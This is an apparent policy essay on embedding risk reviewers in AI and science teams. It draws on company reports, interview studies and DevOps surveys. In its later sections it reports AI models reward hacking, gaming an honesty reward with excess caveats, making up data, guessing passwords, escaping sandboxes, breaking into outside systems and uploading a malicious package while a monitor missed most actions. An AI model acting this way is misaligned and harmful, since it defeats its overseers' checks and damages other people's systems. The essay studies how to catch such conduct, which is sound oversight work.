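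The focal points can also clear low-risk cases themselves, which leaves the board more time for harder ones. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* cites a case study by the research firm Gartner that lists faster review of low-risk cases among the benefits. This is plausible, since these projects don't have to wait for the board. However, the article appears on IBM's own site, and it gives no review times, so it doesn't show how much time was saved.

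The arrangement is weakest when a focal point decides that a project in their own business unit is low-risk, because a wrong decision keeps the project away from the people most likely to correct it. IBM limits this discretion by giving focal points the board's earlier decisions and a list of uses that always need its approval. It would also be sensible for someone outside the unit to check a random sample of cleared cases, because wrongly cleared cases don't appear among those that focal points escalate.

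### Authority and personal risk

Company pages rarely describe what happens to a reviewer who annoys an important manager. Interview studies cover this better, but the best-known ones are from 2019 to 2023, and the programs they describe have since changed.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd introduced the term "ethics owners" in *Owning Ethics* (2019), which draws on interviews in Silicon Valley. An ethics owner is responsible for ethics across a company, usually without power over the teams that would have to change. Metcalf and colleagues argued that three common beliefs limited what ethics owners could do. Companies trusted talented engineers to judge their own work, expected ethical problems to have technical solutions, and were reluctant to accept solutions that hurt them in the market. An ethics owner who succeeded by turning a problem into a checklist that engineers liked could lose the substance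 of the problem.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Interviewees commonly described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as critical press coverage. People often did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and their managers judged them by product measures that gave them little credit for it. Software security champions have the same complaint. The interviewees wanted companies to build the work into normal product development and reward it, which is roughly what Microsoft and IBM now say they are trying to do.

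Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers had trouble getting attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and struggled to express their concerns in the numbers managers used to set goals. Those who raised objections anyway took on the personal risk largely as individuals, and workers from marginalised backgrounds were especially exposed.

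Frequent reorganisations made all of this harder because they broke up the relationships through which these workers learned what was going on. This is a particular problem for embedded review, because a company that reshuffles its teams every few months keeps losing what its reviewers have learned about them.

These studies rely on what people remember and are willing to tell a researcher, so they cannot show how often companies ignore a good objection. But more recent interviews with privacy-minded designers by Yao and colleagues (2026) suggest that the basic problem persists, since managers could still end a privacy argument by ordering designers to do only what the law required. Microsoft's vice presidents and council may give a champion more support than those designers had. In the past year Microsoft has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which should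 help in a serious dispute. However, a champion is more likely to worry about smaller consequences, such as a lukewarm performance review six months after she delayed a launch.

### When a central team disappears

Several AI companies have broken up a central ethics or safety team and moved its members elsewhere. Their explanations often resemble the argument for embedding, which is that specialists will have more influence if they sit with the people who build the technology. Whether they do depends largely on what the company keeps at the centre.

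Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which had helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to products, in March 2023. Microsoft says that in 2022 it invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service and moved some Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Microsoft's stated reason was that it had learned from experience which structures worked best for getting responsible AI practices adopted across the company.

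The technology newsletter Platformer, which broke the story, reported that the team had once had about 30 members and that an executive had told them of intense pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. A former employee said the team's job was "to create rules in areas where there were none", a comment repeated in Neowin's *Microsoft emphasizes responsible AI principles after laying off ethical AI team*. The Office of Responsible AI still wrote company-wide rules, but the critics feared losing the group that worked out what those rules meant for a particular product. Moving some of its members into design teams may have preserved part of that skill, but they now worked for the people whose designs they might have to criticise.

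Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members were moving to the generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the former members would continue to support that work across the company. Critics replied that the team had already been weak. Press reports described earlier cuts, little autonomy, and long negotiations with other departments before the team could put anything into practice. If that is right, the reorganisation ended an arrangement that wasn't working well, but it's hard to see how the same people would gain authority by joining the product group.

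The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 is a less direct comparison, because the team was a research group looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its wider research. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

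OpenAI's Superalignment team shows the risk of relying too much on an organisation chart. When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to this. According to critics, the team couldn't get what it needed despite having prominent leaders and a budget on paper.

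In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team of six or seven people, whose job was mainly to explain the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and the other members moved to different teams. The closure is fairly weak evidence about how OpenAI checks its research, because the team didn't review experiments, though some commentators saw it as the loss of another safety-related group.

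Embedding differs from dispersal in that a central risk function with its own head and budget remains. Without that function, a specialist is in the same position as one the research team hired itself. If she leaves, the research lead can fill her post with another engineer, whereas a central function could send another risk specialist.

By this test, Microsoft kept a central function and lost an intermediate team, while Meta's announced changes look much closer to dispersal. The test is harder to apply to OpenAI in 2024, because it ended Superalignment as a separate group but kept a Preparedness team, which assessed models for severe risks. Researchers who joined other groups might well have done good safety work there, but a company shouldn't count them as independent reviewers, because they would have been working as members of those groups.

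### Reviewers inside research teams

Microsoft's champions work mainly in product, engineering and sales groups, and IBM's focal points represent business units, so neither program shows much about who challenges a researcher during a training run. That is the more important question for companies that train the most capable models, but their best-known public documents mostly describe who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

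OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from different parts of the company. The group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), research or product teams review the remaining risk, and reviewers from several disciplines join them as needed. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards. Both arrangements bring in expertise from outside the team, but at a formal review stage rather than during daily research work.

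Google DeepMind has published somewhat more about reviewing research itself. In 2022 it described an internal review committee that met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. The committee included machine learning researchers, ethicists, and safety and security specialists. It discussed AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes, before its release. A committee that meets every two weeks can follow a long project reasonably well, but it would have more trouble with a training run whose design changes between meetings.

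Anthropic comes closest to describing a second line for research. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team, introduced in 2024, tries to find flaws in the company's alignment techniques and evaluations. In 2025 the team reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work, and published an assessment that included the team's disagreements with the report. The team's members are researchers who can argue with other researchers on technical grounds. But a team that criticises a finished report may not have spent the previous months with the people who trained the model.

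None of these arrangements rules out embedded reviewers. A central safety team could post someone to a research group for six months without mentioning it in a public framework, and safety researchers at these companies presumably talk to their colleagues every day. An outsider could tell whether they act as embedded reviewers only by knowing who evaluates their performance, how much of their time is set aside for review, and what happened the last time one of them disagreed with a research lead. A company could publish all of this without revealing anything about how its models work.

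## What happened when reviewers worked inside scientific laboratories?

Outsiders know more about reviewers in university laboratories, mainly because many of those reviewers were academics who published papers about their work. Laboratories also resemble AI research teams more closely than product teams do, because research groups change their plans when an experiment gives a surprising result, while a product team usually knows what it has agreed to ship. However, the reviewers wrote most of these accounts themselves, and they were often more interested in the social effects of research than in accidents.

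### Twelve weeks of questions

In socio-technical integration research (STIR), a social scientist joins a laboratory, usually for 12 weeks, and questions researchers about their decisions as they make them. Erik Fisher developed the method while he was a member of a nanoscale engineering laboratory. According to the project's web page, *sociotechnical integration research*, STIR studies had taken place in more than two dozen laboratories on three continents by 2014. Ten doctoral students were responsible for a coordinated set of 20 studies, according to an annual report from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University. The method has since spread from nanotechnology to other fields, including AI.

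Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, describe the procedure in detail. They studied early-career researchers in virology, physics and engineering on a large German project. Each participant first gave an interview about their work and its place in society. Then came a weekly conversation built around a grid of four boxes:

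- **Opportunity:** a decision the researcher has to make soon.
- **Considerations:** what matters to that decision.
- **Alternatives:** other ways to handle it.
- **Outcomes:** the most likely choices and what might follow from them.

The interviewer goes through the boxes with the researcher, returning to earlier ones as needed, then asks the researcher to check the interview notes. After 12 weeks the interviewer repeats the opening interview. Throughout, she looks for a sequence in which something influences the researcher's decisions unnoticed, and the researcher then becomes aware of it and finally acts on it deliberately.

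She isn't supposed to introduce her own values or suggestions. In the hypothetical case of the forty coding environments, she could ask what the researcher had considered before adding them, which might prompt the researcher to check what the scoring program receives. But if she already suspected that it was receiving the model's reasoning, she couldn't say so. This restraint makes sense in a study of how scientists reflect, but an embedded risk reviewer who followed it would do the job badly.

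Five people joined the German study, and one left after five weeks for lack of time. Three of the five took part by video after the first visit, so "embedded" overstates the arrangement for them. One participant looked for ways to make a product cheaper after realising that cost would affect who could use it. Another redistributed project funds within their research group. These were real decisions, but the paper doesn't describe a change to an experimental procedure. According to the STIR web page, researchers in earlier studies went further and altered their material practices and research directions.

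In the paper's most detailed example, one researcher in the first week saw talking to the public as time taken from the laboratory. By the twelfth week, the same researcher was promising to take part in the institute's open day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues present this as a step from reflection to action, but the researcher had just received encouraging feedback from the public and said it had made them more confident. That feedback may have influenced the researcher more than the weekly questions did. The promise was also a fairly modest change, and the study ended before anyone could check whether the researcher kept it.

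Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the effect of the conversations from ordinary professional development, and that an interviewer may steer towards topics where she expects reflection. The study had no comparison group, and participants had spent three months learning what interested the interviewer, which could easily have affected their answers the second time. The study is decent evidence that researchers can think about wider consequences during a project without stopping work, but weak evidence that the method caused them to do so.

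According to Grantome's record of the original grant, researchers in the laboratory could also choose whether to act on anything that emerged. They could change an experiment if they found the questions useful, or carry on as before if they did not.

### Advice on request

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most biomedical research on human subjects before it starts. These boards are committees that protect the people who take part in studies. In 2005 the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics added a much less formal source of advice, the Benchside Ethics Consultation Service. The center modeled it on the hospital ethicists who advise doctors about difficult cases, but also opened it to scientists who never see a patient.

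Researchers can contact the Benchside Ethics Consultation Service by phone, email or web form, according to its *Consultation Procedure*. The person who takes the request can settle a simple matter immediately. For a harder one, the core team meets, with other experts if needed. The researcher receives a written report within 48 hours of the consultation. It describes the background and issues and makes specific recommendations where appropriate.

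According to Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics' *Benchside Consultation*, a consultation doesn't count as approval, so a researcher can't use it to get around the review board. The consultant can't forbid the work either. In an interview with Ipaktchian (2012), David Magnus, who directed the centre, explained this by stressing the value of a forum that was neither threatening nor regulatory. A scientist can tell a consultant about the worst feature of a half-formed plan and get help with it, but might be more guarded in front of a committee that could reject the plan.

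The service seems to have helped at least some of the people who used it. Cho, Tobin and colleagues (2008) report in *Research Ethics Consultation* that consultations led to changes in study designs, research procedures and consent forms, as well as in grant applications, publications and institutional policies. This evidence comes from the service's own staff, but the changes were to the research itself, so they are more relevant to AI companies than a scientist's new interest in open days. Researchers who used the service particularly valued concrete recommendations, which a STIR interviewer is supposed to withhold. Cho and colleagues also found that consultants needed to understand scientific methods. Consultants who don't know how an experiment works are unlikely to give concrete recommendations about it.

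The obvious weakness of a consultation service is that researchers have to ask for help. McCormick, Boyce and Cho (2009), in *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications*, surveyed 856 researchers at seven American universities. They found that 41% said their research had never raised an ethical or social question, and 53% didn't expect their current or planned work to raise one. Many of them may have been right, since most did some basic research and only a third worked with human subjects or their data. But researchers who have missed a question also see no reason to call, so the consultants can't tell the two groups apart.

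About half of the respondents thought researchers at their institution would find a consultation service at least moderately useful, but only 36% said this of themselves. One professor was sure that the university needed such a service but that his or her current projects did not.

Even when the consultant has no power to stop a project, a consultation that seems harmless to the head of a laboratory can seem risky to a junior researcher who has noticed a problem. A postdoctoral researcher told McCormick and colleagues that going for a consultation could mean "trouble with my boss". The boss could still resent the researcher for discussing the project outside the laboratory.

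Data on who uses research ethics consultation services fit this concern. Taylor, Porter and colleagues (2022), in *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services*, received answers from 43 active services in the United States and Canada. Sixty per cent named the scientists who lead studies as their most frequent users, and only 20% named other members of the study team. This may be because study design was the most common subject of consultations, and designing a study is largely the leader's job. But a service that hears mainly from study leaders will learn little about what those leaders overlook.

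Almost two-thirds of the services had handled fewer than ten cases in the past year, and almost half relied on one or two consultants. That may be enough if most researchers have few difficult questions.

Only 28% of services actively evaluated their work, mostly by asking users whether they were satisfied. Two services counted the applications that review boards later approved and the grants that researchers won. By these measures, a consultant who persuaded someone to abandon a harmful study would have failed, because the study would produce no approval or grant. Two respondents to Taylor and colleagues proposed a randomised trial to find out whether advice makes approval more likely. Randomisation would address the problem that careful researchers may be more likely to seek advice, but the trial would still measure approval rather than harm.

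### Ethicists on medical AI projects

In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) proposed adding ethicists to teams that develop medical AI. They recommended that the ethicist talk regularly with the technical staff, deal with problems as they arise, and explain the ethical theory behind any position. An engineer should then be able to see why the ethicist objects and argue with the reasons.

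*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes seven projects that used this approach after a pilot at the Technical University of Munich in 2019. At the start, the ethicist reads the relevant research, works out whom the technology will affect, and agrees on her role with the team. During development, she attends team meetings, watches how people work, interviews colleagues and outsiders, and brings back problems for the team to solve. At the end, she helps ensure that publications report the technology's limitations. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, much more than the few hours a week that a software champion gets.

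Some of this work improved documentation. In a project on diagnosing skin disease, a workshop informed the published account of the model's limitations and produced a model card, a short document describing, for later users, what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. In another project, an ethicist studied trials of brain implants and found unanswered questions about what happens when a trial ends, such as who maintains the implant. The team identified who should help write exit plans for patients.

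Other work concerned the technology more directly. One team was building a program to advise hospitals on moral dilemmas about treatment. The team looked for relevant facts that the program might leave out, and concluded that it should weigh a patient's likely quality of life after treatment as well as any added years. In a project on chest X-rays, tests showed that the gap in a model's performance between men and women was wider among older patients than younger ones, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. A developer who tested only for sex and age separately could have missed this. Finding the fault was valuable, but did not by itself repair the model.

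Willem and colleagues ran these projects and chose the examples, so their paper shows what an embedded ethicist can contribute rather than what one usually contributes. It also doesn't compare the projects with similar ones that had no ethicist. Someone else might have found some of the same faults, perhaps a peer reviewer who asked for the X-ray results by age and sex.

The ethicists were sometimes too involved to judge the result independently. The moral-dilemma team consisted of two software engineers, a doctor and an ethicist, who together chose the program's moral framework. Including an ethicist in the design is sensible, but if the same ethicist later had to decide whether the framework was acceptable, they would be reviewing their own work.

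Willem and colleagues warn that interviewing a colleague can build trust but can also lead the colleague to leave things out. The colleague may assume that the ethicist already knows something, or may not want to share an awkward experience with someone they will soon see in a meeting. This concern is narrower than a general fear that closeness erodes critical distance. The ethicist can ask for more detail, but is also supposed to respect the working relationship. An embedded AI reviewer would face the same choice, and would sometimes have to press for the missing detail if it concerned a dangerous experiment.

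Technical colleagues often hoped that the ethicist could take over the job of an external ethics board and rule on whether their research was ethical. Willem and colleagues resisted this and recommend setting the limits of the role in the project plan. Some of the engineers may have wanted a clear answer instead of another workshop. They may also have expected a more sympathetic ruling from somebody they knew.

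### Safety officers in chemistry

Chemistry laboratories have a closer equivalent of the champion. At the University of Minnesota, students and staff serve as safety officers through the Joint Safety Team. Like software champions, they do this alongside another job. An officer might show newcomers how the group handles dangerous materials, look out for missing goggles or unlabelled waste, and raise problems with the group.

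The officer may also depend more on the person in charge than a champion does. A research manager can reduce a champion's bonus, but a professor can decide that a student officer's thesis needs another year. However, the officer's objections are often easier to defend because the risk is obvious, as when a colleague pours acid without goggles.

Such problems are also easier to measure, because an outside inspector can count people without eye protection and unlabelled bottles before and after a group appoints an officer. If a department introduces officers in some groups earlier than in others, it can compare the groups over the same months. Accident records are as hard to interpret as counts of software flaws, because a good officer encourages people to report more accidents.

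### Advice without a veto

The researchers who used Stanford's service valued its advice, and some of the engineers in Munich asked for more judgement than the ethicists wanted to give. But these people had already sought out an ethicist or joined a project that included one, so their reactions are weak evidence that researchers in general welcome reviewers whose advice they can ignore.

Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, give a better idea of how researchers in general respond. They offered laboratories at the University of Illinois a single 90-minute discussion of how the group managed its data. The facilitator would not evaluate anyone or make suggestions. The university emailed invitations to 968 heads of laboratories. Fifty-one were interested enough to discuss it, 36 enrolled, and 19 laboratories completed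 the study, or about 2% of those invited. Some heads probably never read the email, and others failed to qualify because too few of their staff agreed to take part. Still, taking away the reviewer's power wasn't enough to get most laboratories to take part.

Participants answered a survey before the discussion and again about four months later. They became more likely to say that talking within the laboratory had changed their views on ethical research practice. They also seemed more likely to say that their laboratory had a data management plan, although the laboratories hadn't written new plans as a result. The most plausible explanation is that more people had learned of existing plans. Plemmons and colleagues compared the changes with those in an untreated group from their earlier randomised trial at a different university, which makes this study better controlled than the German one.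 It still relies mostly on what participants said about themselves and their laboratories.

None of this work measured how many harmful experiments or accidents a reviewer prevented. The wider literature on researchers who join other organisations has a similar gap. *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, a systematic map of the evidence, concludes that it is unclear what changes to expect from these arrangements or whether they last. Ethical advice is especially hard to test because some of the harms it is meant to prevent would occur years later, in hospitals with no connection to the ethicist.

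The studies also can't show that researchers welcomed the advice because the reviewers had no veto. Testing this would require giving similar reviewers the authority to stop work in some laboratories and only an advisory role in others, then comparing what researchers told the reviewers and what the researchers changed. Researchers might hide more from a reviewer who can halt their work, but they might also take that reviewer's objections more seriously.

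Stanford could safely give its consultants no veto because the review board could block research on human subjects. If a scientist ignored good advice about risks to patients, the board, which was outside the laboratory, could still refuse to let the study begin. An AI company that hired a friendly adviser but had nobody with the power to block a study would be copying only the easier part of Stanford's arrangement.

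## How does review run during a training project, and is it faster than a gate?

An AI company that wants its reviewer to be more than a friendly adviser has to decide what he does day to day. Suppose it assigns a risk specialist to the coding team from the earlier example in the week the team first proposes its training run, and he stays until other employees are using the finished model. This project is invented because AI companies publish little about this kind of work, but most of the problems in it happened at Anthropic or OpenAI.

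The project has five stages: planning, building the RL environments, training the model, evaluating it, and using it inside the company. The team will make hundreds of small decisions. If the reviewer has to approve them all, he becomes a gate, even though he works inside the team. A sensible rule is that he settles whatever is easy to undo, and escalates anything that commits the company or that he and the research lead can't agree on.

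| Stage | What he records | What he may settle alone | What he must escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Likely ways to cheat, planned checks, signs that would stop the run | Extra logging; how many samples to inspect | A training method or tool that no existing rule covers |
| Environment building | Each environment's owner, version and faults; the reason for every dismissed flag | Returning a faulty environment to its owner; readmitting it after a routine fix | A fault that other teams may share; any environment he helped design |
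| Run | Changes to scoring; odd outputs and the saved version of the model in which they first appeared | Wider sampling; a closer look at one environment | A suspected sandbox escape; training on the chain of thought; discarding days of training |
| Evaluation | Model version, test conditions, uncertainty in the results | Repeating a test; rejecting a broken one | A choice between a safer model and a more useful one |
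| Internal use | Who has access and with which safeguards; incidents and near misses | Closer monitoring of the team's own use | Wider access; weaker safeguards; any action against an outside system |

### Planning the run and building the environments

The reviewer reads the plan before there is any model output. It lists the tasks, the scoring, the tools the model will have and the networks it can reach. The reviewer asks how a model could score well without doing the work, what the scoring program receives besides the answer, and what would make the team stop. The team should write down its stopping conditions before training starts, because after two weeks of expensive computing everyone has a reason to explain away a bad sign.

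A reviewer at a gate could ask all of this too, because the plan is written down and changes fairly slowly, so an hour's meeting can cover it. Embedding probably adds least at this stage, although an embedded reviewer will still remember in week three what the team promised in week one.

Environment building is harder to review because there is so much material. The reviewer reads samples of the scoring programs' inputs, tries a few tasks himself and reads an earlier model's attempts at them. Above all, he should check whether the model can do each task without cheating. Anthropic has found that environments where a model can cheat, or must cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

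The training of Claude Mythos 5 included some tasks like that. In a few exercises with simulated websites and applications, a fault made the intended solution unavailable. According to Anthropic, the model sometimes responded by making up data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts, and reasoned that this was acceptable because nothing was real. It did so in about 0.025% of all training episodes.

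A reviewer sampling episodes at random from the whole run would need to read about 12,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Early in the run, however, the rate within the affected kinds of task was about 0.65%, so a reviewer who knew to sample those tasks at that stage would need only about 460. This is a good reason to know a team's environments well. But 460 transcripts is still a lot to read, and Anthropic found the pattern by scanning its environments, so a reviewer in a central office could have used the same results.

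### Anthropic's review in spring 2026

Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 is the clearest public case of this stage falling behind. Anthropic had noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, and afterward it started using a handful of classifiers, programs that sort a model's outputs into acceptable and suspect. By that spring it was automatically reviewing every environment before and during training runs, but it still couldn't vet new environments as fast as it produced them.

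The company had also traced the accidental training on the model's chain of thought to several misconfigurations in the software that ran its production environments. Untidy code had built up in that software and was causing other problems.

During the month-long freeze in April, the teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the software. From then on, every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification. Environment owners used the freeze to test and fix their work. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use, and every fixed environment had to pass the rebuilt review process before it could enter another training run.

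The split between fixing and certifying makes sense because an environment's owner knows why it works as it does and can usually repair it fastest, but may also be the last person to notice what is wrong with it. The freeze also helped, because a backlog shrinks quickly when nothing new arrives.

Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags its human reviewers dismissed, or whether those reviewers sat with the owners, in a central team or elsewhere. The case shows the limits of human review under load, but without those details it isn't evidence that embedding was at fault.

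An example with invented numbers shows why such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, of which 100 are faulty, and its automated monitor flags 90 of the faulty ones and 180 of the sound ones. At half an hour per flag, one person needs more than three working weeks to review all 270 flags, two thirds of which are false alarms. If that person wrongly dismisses one in ten of the genuine flags, nine faulty environments go back into training, along with the ten that the monitor missed.

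Anthropic's remedies fit this account fairly well. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its monitoring more precise. In the example, halving the false alarms would give the reviewer 45 more hours for the remaining flags. A second person could also recheck a sample of the dismissals if the reviewer had written down the reasons.

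More review doesn't always find more faults. For a while, Anthropic ran an extra check on a representative sample of its data and rewards from post-training, the later phase of training that includes RL. The check tested whether the sample agreed with the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. According to the October 2026 update of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company no longer runs it routinely. A recent repeat also flagged nothing. The existing reviews may have been good, or the extra check may have missed the same faults they did.

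### During the run

Once training starts, the reviewer sees scores, samples of the model's outputs, monitor alerts and change requests. The reviewer tries to find out why a score has suddenly jumped and whether the model is carrying a habit from one environment into others. Mythos Preview showed such a habit in February, when it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. The same model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats, which a busy researcher could easily mistake for an improvement.

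The reviewer's records are most useful when something has already gone wrong. Anthropic dealt with the February problem by going back to a version of the model saved before it learned the behaviour, and by changing the environments before resuming training. A team can do that only if it knows roughly when the behaviour began. The reviewer can decide alone to read more samples, but throwing away three days of training is expensive enough that somebody senior should decide.

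Some problems leave no time for discussion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it generates, then pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

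Under this rule, the run stops unless someone can explain the alarm, so nobody has to argue for stopping it. The people paged include some who know the run, so a strange but harmless action needn't delay training by a day. OpenAI puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute a model uses to generate text.

An embedded reviewer could help explain false alarms, but works only about 40 of the week's 168 hours. Round-the-clock cover by reviewers who know the team equally well would take more than four full-time people per team, not counting cover for holidays. A rota shared between teams would need far fewer reviewers, but they would need written notes clear enough for someone unfamiliar with the team to use in the middle of the night.

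Even a fast human response may be too slow. OpenAI reported that an internal model took about an hour to find a vulnerability in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub, a code-sharing site. An alert and the decision that follows it could take about as long. In its test environments, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. The reviewer then decides whether the task may start again. OpenAI took a similar approach after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then judged each piece of work separately before letting it resume.

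### Evaluation and internal use

Before reading any test results, the reviewer should check the test. Anthropic now asks outside testers to first have the model attack its own sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm that the task has a solution. It also wants limits written into prompts as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule, but a claim that there is no connection is false. In the incidents Anthropic reported in July, the prompts said that Claude had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

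A small, ambiguous result is harder to deal with than a broken test. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first trained in some early environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting that it had failed. The second trained without those environments and was penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

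Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out those environments was a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from the middle of the run with more environments of this kind. The resulting version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The experiment used a broader set of environments than the original one, so it doesn't measure exactly what Anthropic lost by leaving the original ones out.

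An embedded reviewer might not have prevented this. He could have pointed to a small difference, but a research lead could reasonably have called it noise, and enthusiastic colleagues preferred the other version. He could have repeated the tests on his own authority, but the choice between the versions traded safety against usability for the whole company. He should have escalated that choice and written down the uncertainty, including that nobody yet knew how much the missing environments mattered.

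When employees start using the model, the reviewer sees logs of real work, monitoring alerts and requests for wider access. Real work can last for days, so it may reveal behaviour that the tests were too short to show. After its long-running model caused new kinds of failure, OpenAI paused access to it, built evaluations based on those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

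The reviewer should also look at the model's actions separately from its explanation. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to flag only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But the monitor needed the reasoning to catch another of the incidents, so it makes sense to read a transcript both with and without it.

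By now most of the model's users work in other teams, where the coding team's reviewer can't see them and his knowledge can easily go unused. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for problems. If the coding team's reviewer has noted that the model tends to guess passwords when it gets stuck, a colleague in the finance department's risk team should be able to learn this before giving the model access to the payroll.

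### Outside approval in ordinary software teams

In these accounts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how long its researchers wait for a decision. The best figures on speed therefore come from ordinary software, mostly from surveys linked to DORA, a research program on software delivery that is now part of Google Cloud. The surveys ask how quickly teams release changes and how often a release degrades the service and needs repair. Many companies use a form of gate review in which a committee outside the team, called a change advisory board, has to approve changes.

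The 2014 survey received more than 9,200 responses, according to Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014). Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014), written by one of the report's co-authors, says that outside approval significantly reduced throughput and did almost nothing for stability, compared with review by fellow developers.

In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), which had almost 1,000 respondents, those who needed approval from an outside body or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Teams in that group typically took between one and six months to get finished code running, and 46–60% of their changes failed, compared with less than a day and at most 15% for the best teams. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly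 understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best group, so a company can probably improve performance just by explaining its existing process.

The figure of 2.6 is less dramatic than it sounds because only 12% of respondents were low performers. If half of all respondents had faced formal approval, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the other half. Most teams with formal approval would still have performed better than the low performers.

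DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them together. More can go wrong in a bigger release, and the cause is harder to find. The survey data supported this. The coding team might do the same, since a researcher who expects to wait until Thursday would ask for forty environments at once instead of five.

The surveys cannot show that approval boards caused the poor results, though, because each survey records an organisation at a single moment. Poor results may instead have led organisations to set up boards, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases have gone wrong. The 2019 respondents were recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they were probably more interested in modern software methods than most developers. DORA gives a margin of error of 3%, but that would only be right for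 a random sample.

The 2019 text describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated" with failure rates in earlier research. Read literally, this means that teams with more approval had fewer failures, which contradicts the 2014 summary. The wording is most likely a slip, because the next paragraph describes the lack of any link between heavy approval and lower failure rates as consistent with the earlier work.

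The same finding is often credited to *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, the book used the surveys from 2014 to 2017, so it doesn't independently confirm the 2014 result. Forrester's *The New Change Management* is a better independent check because it draws on different research. In that research, sending every change to a board didn't correlate with availability or failure rates, but effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. The problem may therefore be boards that review every change, however small the risk.

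The UK's financial regulator found that boards at the firms it examined approved over 90% of major changes, and that some boards rejected none in 2019, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. The boards may have added little, or developers may have fixed their weakest proposals before submitting them because they knew a board would read them. How often a board's questions changed something would be a better test of its usefulness than its approval rate.

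Puppet's *2019 State of DevOps Report*, which is separate from DORA's, has the survey result closest to embedding. Of the firms that had integrated security most fully into their development work, 61% could release on demand, a significantly higher rate than among firms that had integrated it less. But firms that are good at integrating security are often good at releasing software too, and Puppet sells software for automating this kind of work.

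DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that developers review each other's changes, with automated tests to help, and that riskier changes get extra scrutiny. It also recommends keeping the boards for coordination and for business decisions that involve a trade-off. The choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 was such a decision. A fellow developer who checks code is much closer to a champion than to an embedded reviewer, so the surveys give some support for moving routine checks into the team, but less for placing a specialist there.

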